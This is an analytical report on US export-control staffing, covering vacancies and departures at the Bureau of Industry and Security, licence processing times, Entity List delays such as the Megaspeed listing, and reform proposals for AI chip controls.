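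The same approach could work for chipmaking machines. A ban on spare parts would have to start quickly because factories can stockpile them, but a ban on visits by foreign engineers could allow more time because engineers cannot make repairs before the machines need them.

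## Unfilled posts and staff losses at the export-control agency

Critics in Congress and industry often blame slow decisions on unfilled posts at BIS. The agency has lost about a fifth of its staff since 2024, and the unit that writes its rules had no confirmed head for at least the first 18 months of President Trump's second term. How much this delayed the chip restrictions depends on what work the missing staff would have done.

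### Who decides what

An under secretary of commerce heads BIS, and two assistant secretaries run its main units. All three need Senate confirmation. *Export Controls* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, describes how the units divide the work. Export Administration writes the rules and reviews licence applications. Export Enforcement investigates violations and checks what buyers do with the goods.

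Licensing officers have nine days to make the first review of an application. They can then refer it to the Defense, Energy and State departments, which have 30 days to recommend a decision. If the departments disagree, the case goes to one committee and then, if necessary, to a second. BIS must decide within 90 days or refer the case to the president, although some delays, such as waiting for an applicant to answer questions, do not count toward the limit. The under secretary rules on appeals but has no defined role in ordinary applications.

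A different committee decides whom to put on the Entity List. It includes the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments and sometimes the Treasury, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). An under secretary who favours a listing therefore has to work with the other departments, and they depend on Commerce to issue it.

The officers abroad visit buyers to check that goods are where they should be. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in the fiscal year ending September 2025. Officers posted abroad made about 88 per cent of them, or about 65 checks for each of the 25 officers. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks took place before a shipment, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress*. A vacancy abroad therefore mostly makes it harder to find chips that have already been diverted.

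### Confirmed and acting officials

For much of Trump's first term, BIS had no confirmed under secretary. Nazak Nikakhtar, an assistant secretary in another part of the Commerce Department, carried out the duties for a time.

Early in the second term, in March 2025, the Senate confirmed Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer, as under secretary, according to Legis1. Kessler had worked on trade and on national security issues involving China, but not mainly on export controls.

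The post of assistant secretary for export administration was harder to fill. Trump nominated Landon Heid, who favours a hard line on China, in February 2025 but withdrew the nomination that autumn. In April 2026 the acting head, Steven Haines, was about to move to another part of the department. At a Senate hearing in July, Abby Warren, Trump's nominee to oversee export controls, promised to work with allies and Congress to keep the controls effective, according to IANS's *Trump nominee vows tougher AI export controls* (2026).

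When a post has no confirmed holder, an acting official can still sign rules and run meetings. But acting officials may be less willing to start a long project or argue with another department, because they could lose the job at any time.

### Staff and workload before 2025

Before the recent losses, BIS grew from 403 funded positions in fiscal year 2013 to 585 in 2024, according to GAO. Little of that growth went to the people who write rules and review licences.

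| Part of BIS | Positions in 2013 | Positions in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Administration | 217 | 218 |
| Export Enforcement | 171 | 247 |
| All of BIS | 403 | 585 |

More than half of the 182 new positions went to an office that BIS set up in 2022 to keep risky foreign technology out of American supply chains. The office's work has little to do with exports. One of its rules, for instance, bans certain Chinese software from cars sold in the United States.

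BIS processed 37,943 licence applications in 2023, up 53 per cent from 24,782 in 2013. Applications per position in Export Administration rose from 114 to 174, though many people in the unit do other work. Annual additions to the Entity List rose from 185 to 465.

It is unclear how many people BIS needs. It last made a long-term workforce plan in 2016, and GAO found no mention of that plan in budget requests after fiscal year 2017. BIS told GAO that it had used a staffing model in 2024 but did not provide the model. At the end of fiscal year 2024, 52 of its 585 positions (about 9 per cent) were vacant.

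### Departures since 2025

The most detailed account of the departures is a Bloomberg investigation from April 2026, which appears in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. Citing the government's personnel office, it reports that BIS's workforce has shrunk by 101 employees, or 19 per cent, since 2024. That implies a starting workforce of about 532, which is consistent with GAO's count of 533 filled positions. If BIS still had 585 funded positions, about 26 per cent of them would be vacant.

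Export Administration lost nearly a fifth of its 218 employees. Ten of its 12 most senior jobs changed hands after the start of 2025, and some had three different holders. The director responsible for semiconductor licences left, as did at least 15 licensing officers. An office that worked with allied governments on export controls had no staff left. A person familiar with the bureau's operations told Bloomberg that many of those who left were disgruntled and did not want to change how they worked.

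A similar figure for the whole Commerce Department is easy to confuse with the one for BIS. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren (2026), the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, wrote to the department's leaders that the department had lost roughly 20 per cent of its staff, and linked this to delays at BIS. Her source, GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026), reports 9,521 departures from the department in 2025, or 21 per cent of its average workforce, but gives no separate figure for BIS.

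That percentage includes everyone who left, even those the department replaced. The department's total workforce fell by 14 per cent, from 48,804 to 42,084. BIS's total workforce fell by 19 per cent over a slightly longer period, so BIS seems to have shrunk more than the department as a whole.

### How long licences take

BIS took an average of 38 days to process a licence application in fiscal year 2023 and 62 days in 2025. Senator Warren's letter cites these figures as evidence of a decline under the current leadership. But BIS's annual report gives an average of 60 days for 2024, so 22 of the 24 extra days came before Trump returned to office and before most of the departures. The 2025 average also includes the effects of a 43-day government shutdown.

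BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, 20 per cent fewer than in fiscal year 2023. Much of the drop may have occurred because the bureau received fewer applications. The person familiar with its operations told Bloomberg that applications fell 15 per cent between 2024 and 2025.

The 62-day average can understate delays because it covers only applications that BIS has finished processing. Suppose BIS receives 100 applications, processes 80 in 40 days each and holds the other 20 for 300 days. The published average will be 40 days until BIS decides the held cases, although the average for all 100 is 92 days.

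Exporters report long waits. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* describes a survey from January to March 2026 in which 56 per cent of respondents gave an average review time of more than 180 days. Only 22 per cent said their reviews usually finished within the legal limit. Companies that sold mainly to China reported a median of 210 days, compared with 135 for the others.

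The survey received only 31 usable responses, just seven of them from companies that did not sell mainly to China. Three industry associations sent out the questionnaire, two-thirds of respondents were semiconductor firms, and companies with complaints had more reason to answer.

A July 2026 survey by the US-China Business Council, which represents American companies in China, also received 31 responses. *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026) reports that 66 per cent had licences pending for at least three months and 31 per cent for one to two years. These companies also have an interest in faster approvals. The two surveys are better evidence that very long waits occur than of how common they are.

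### Two opposite effects of a slow agency

Slow licensing tightens an existing restriction, because a pending application blocks sales just as a refusal would. For example, Nvidia was still waiting for licences to sell its H20 chips after the government agreed in July 2025 to allow the sales.

Unlike slow licensing, slow rule-writing lets more chips reach buyers, because a product stays legal to sell until a rule covers it. At Nvidia's early 2025 sales rate of about $64 million a day, a month's delay in restricting the H20 let through about $1.9 billion worth, the same amount that a month's delay in licensing it held back.

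| Slow task | What happens in the meantime | Effect on the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding a licence application | The seller cannot ship | Tighter |
| Writing a rule that loosens a restriction | The old limit still applies | Tighter |
| Writing a rule that adds a restriction | Buyers can still order the product | Looser |
| Adding a company to the Entity List | The company can keep buying goods that need no licence | Looser |
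| Investigating a smuggler | The smuggler can keep buying | Looser |

Export Administration handles both licensing and rule-writing. Moving experts from licensing to new rules would tighten existing restrictions and close gaps sooner, while moving them the other way would speed up sales and let gaps last longer. It is therefore hard to tell from the total number of vacancies whether Chinese buyers gain or lose from them.

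Slow licensing also does little to restrict a buyer who can get a similar product elsewhere. In Zheng's survey, 82 per cent of companies said their pending licences were for items with comparable alternatives from non-US suppliers. That is plausible for many industrial goods but less so for the most advanced AI chips. Delays can also hold up exports to allies, which does nothing to limit Chinese computing power. Semiconductor companies reported an average wait of 76 days in the first half of 2025 for licences to export to countries such as Canada, Japan and Britain.

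BIS has also become stricter on purpose, and describes the change as an end to "rubber-stamping". It granted 16 new licences for companies on the Entity List between April and December 2025, and says the previous administration granted more than 2,100, mostly for Huawei and SMIC. The periods differ in length, but the gap is too large for a staff shortage to explain.

### Whether vacancies cause the delays

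In Trump's first term, BIS imposed the Huawei restrictions of May 2019 and May 2020 without a confirmed under secretary, which suggests that missing leaders are not the main cause of delay. These restrictions were among the strictest measures the United States had taken against a Chinese technology company. The 12 months between them gave Huawei time to stockpile. A confirmed under secretary might have acted sooner, but nothing suggests that the vacancy caused the delay.

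The agency was not always faster when it had more staff. Officials took up to a year to restrict the A800 and H800 in 2023, long before the recent departures. In April 2025, when staff were already leaving, BIS stopped H20 sales with a letter to one company.

The Entity List is a better test because the work is similar from month to month. BIS added 142 entities in 2025 while it was losing staff. According to Senator Warren's letter, it then added none between 9 October 2025 and late July 2026. Staff numbers had already been falling for months, so staff losses cannot easily explain such a sudden stop.

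The shutdown in late 2025 could account for the first few weeks of the pause. The trade truce that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, reached at the end of October fits the rest better. Warren also cites a Reuters report that officials held off on acting against more than 100 companies they had already identified as security risks. If that is correct, officials had finished much of the research but had not decided to use it.

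Staff shortages more plausibly explain delays when the rules are complicated. Setting a limit on chip performance that covers the intended products and few others requires people who understand the technology. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reported that the departure of specialists had slowed work on a long-term strategy for AI chip exports. A former official compared the situation to building "a nonproliferation regime with no physicists". The article also said that the National Security Council had lost much of its expertise, so BIS could not simply borrow experts from the White House.

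Lawyers who follow the agency saw less activity too. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, noted that BIS was issuing fewer new regulations after a year of the new administration. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) called BIS "relatively inactive" through June 2026 and listed staff turnover and the shutdown among the factors. Neither account separates the effect of a lack of staff from that of a lack of instructions to write rules. Other officials who want an important rule can also get it written without BIS's own drafters, as happened with the remote-access rule.

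### How much of the licensing backlog staff losses could explain

Suppose BIS could process exactly as many applications as it received in 2024, and call that number 100. Applications then fell by 15 per cent. If the agency's capacity fell by 20 per cent along with its staff, it would receive 85 applications over the next year and process 80. The remaining five would take about 23 days to clear at that rate.

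Losing experienced officers may reduce the agency's capacity by more than the fall in headcount suggests. If capacity fell by 30 per cent, 15 applications would be left over, or 78 days' work. Adding that to the 2024 average of 60 days gives a wait of 138 days, compared with 83 days in the other case.

CSIS found a median of 135 days for companies not focused on China, which is just inside this range, but 210 days for those selling mainly to China, which is well above it. BIS may have lost more of its chip-licensing staff than of its other staff, and applications for China are often harder to assess. But several respondents told CSIS that BIS was holding applications for China at the final stage until its leaders decided on a policy. More licensing officers would not shorten that wait.

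The agency's leaders have also slowed licensing directly. Shortly after Trump took office, officials told licensing officers to suspend all processing, and the pause lasted for months, according to TTNews. In the summer of 2025 an American official called the backlog the longest in more than three decades, Marine Link reported.

Kessler also insisted on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, which earlier under secretaries rarely did. BIS processed about 122 applications per working day in 2025, so spending even five minutes on each would take him more than ten hours a day. A computer system speeds up his checks, and he presumably passes most applications quickly, but a few difficult cases could still hold up many others. Several people told Bloomberg that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, often demanded the final decision as well.

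The department's spokespeople declined to comment to Bloomberg. The person familiar with the bureau's operations called the account of Lutnick's role false and said that closer control by the administration had not caused a backlog. Kush Desai, a White House spokesman, described BIS's approach as "nimble and hands-on". In its annual report, BIS says it processed licences "expeditiously" and points out that its average of 62 days is well below the 90-day limit. This is a fair defence of the average, but it does not explain why some companies' applications have waited for a year.

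Some delays come from how the departments share information. BIS keeps relevant documents in several systems, some of which other departments cannot easily search. Their officials told GAO that they sometimes recommended refusing a licence only to start the dispute process, which would get them the full file. Defense Department officials also found that BIS had removed conditions the departments had agreed on from seven licences. BIS acknowledged doing so for five and said the conditions were repetitive or did not apply to the sale. Such disputes take up time that extra staff would otherwise save.

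### The delayed listing of Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024 on suspicion that it was sending restricted chips to China. The company has denied wrongdoing and says it follows all applicable laws.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | American officials open an investigation |
| May 2025 | Investigators ask Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed |
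| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed; American and Singaporean officials inspect a site and interview its chief executive |
| 10 November 2026 | Megaspeed is still not on the Entity List |
| 13 November 2026 | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly blames the Commerce Department |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS files a rule listing Megaspeed and six other companies |

The dates up to June 2025 come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice departments, reported in *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). The listing came about 17 months after the site inspection.

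Kessler and Lutnick were in office for all of that time, so a vacancy at the top cannot explain the delay. Bessent said that the Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and the US Trade Representative's office had favoured a listing for months, according to Reuters' *Bessent Blames Lutnick for Not Blacklisting Nvidia Partner Megaspeed* (2026). Bessent was taking sides in a public quarrel and may have wanted to shield the Treasury from blame. But if his account is accurate, two permanent members of the listing committee, State and Defense, already favoured a listing.

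A shortage of investigators could have slowed the earlier stages. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that enforcement officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle". The Justice Department was also running a criminal investigation and had asked the Commerce Department for the case, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026). Officials sometimes avoid public action that might alert a suspect, but Megaspeed had known about the inquiry since at least the June 2025 inspection.

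A listing also requires less proof than a prosecution. The rule cites a "significant risk" that the companies would divert advanced chips, not past diversion. Officials could have listed Megaspeed on those grounds without waiting for the criminal case to finish.

The listing came after political pressure to act had grown. Megaspeed was at the centre of a scandal over which Jensen Huang briefly lost his job as Nvidia's chief executive, and BIS filed the rule hours after Nvidia's board reinstated him, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Former Commerce Department officials had also described "micromanaging" and failures to act on evidence of chip smuggling in CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department, lack of action on alleged AI chip smuggling* (2026). BIS probably gained few staff in the ten days after Bessent spoke, yet it then issued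 the rule.

Nvidia's decision to stop selling in June 2025 probably limited the damage, but it bound only Nvidia. The listing requires every company to get a licence before selling any goods subject to American export rules, with a presumption of denial.

### Trade talks and central control compared with staffing

Trade talks explain the pause in Entity List additions better than staff losses do. Current and former officials told The Wire China in 2025 that export controls had become a lower priority than trade negotiations. A few weeks later, China cited the Affiliates Rule as one reason for its new limits on rare earth exports, and the United States suspended the rule under the truce. Bloomberg's sources said career staff had warned Kessler that the rule would be hard to carry out. The person familiar with the bureau's operations disputed this.

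A president may deliberately delay a restriction during negotiations. China supplies rare earths that American factories need, and keeping that supply may seem more important than restricting exports to another company. A larger staff would not have changed that choice, although experienced officials might have predicted China's reaction and suggested a less provocative rule.

The causes also reinforce each other. When leaders insist on making more decisions themselves, specialists have less influence and more reason to leave. As specialists leave, leaders have fewer people they trust with routine cases. The evidence from BIS does not show which came first, and the personnel figures do not include people's reasons for resigning.

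Central control probably accounts for more of the long waits for Chinese licences than staff losses do, and it may also have delayed the Megaspeed listing. Staff losses matter most for technical work that cannot wait for a single decision from the top, such as drafting performance limits or updating them as chips improve. They could matter more if the trade truce ended and the administration wanted many new rules at once.

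### Proposals for reform

In June 2025, GAO recommended a long-term workforce plan for BIS. A useful plan would estimate how many hours each task takes and how much work BIS will have in two or three years. The Commerce Department agreed with this and three other recommendations, but told GAO in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further. GAO still lists all four as open.

The administration wants more money for BIS, mainly for enforcement. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, asked Congress to raise the enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million and the number of positions from 299 to 669. The number of officers abroad would rise from 25 to 65. If they averaged as many checks per officer as in 2025, BIS could complete about 4,200 a year from its foreign posts.

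Export Administration would get only 38 more positions, about one for every ten in enforcement. Kessler said these engineers and technical experts would support enforcement by assessing products and deciding whether they had needed licences. Even if some also helped with new rules, they would only roughly replace the people the unit has lost since 2024. Congress increased BIS's budget by 23 per cent for fiscal year 2026, but most of that extra money was also for enforcement.

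Lutnick argued in April that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, more than the enforcement budget that Kessler requested. But the total depends on a few large cases. The software company Cadence alone paid $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties that year. More agents could shorten the delay in finding diverted chips, but they cannot enforce rules that have not been written.

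In June 2026 senators from both parties proposed a bill on licensing, the Bureau of Industry and Security License Administration Enhancement Act. Its provisions cover technical advisory committees (Bennet 2026, *Bipartisan Senate Bill Would Reform Bureau of Industry & Security*). BIS already had six such committees, but has reportedly stopped most of their work since 2025. Half the companies in Zheng's survey named the lack of meetings as a problem. Reviving the meetings could, however, give some companies earlier warning of new rules.

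CSIS recommends that BIS hire more licensing officers who understand semiconductors, let career staff decide routine cases and regularly publish licence processing times. It also recommends that an outside body check whether BIS meets its deadlines. An August 2025 law requires yearly reports to Congress on certain licence applications involving companies on the Entity List, according to Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025).

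Most of these licensing reforms would help exporters get answers sooner but do less to close gaps in the restrictions. If faster answers meant more approvals, Chinese buyers would receive more chips. Congress could instead set a deadline for decisions on proposed Entity List additions, similar to the 90-day limit for licences. It would need a way to enforce it, since almost a third of the companies in Zheng's survey have had licence applications pending for more than a year.
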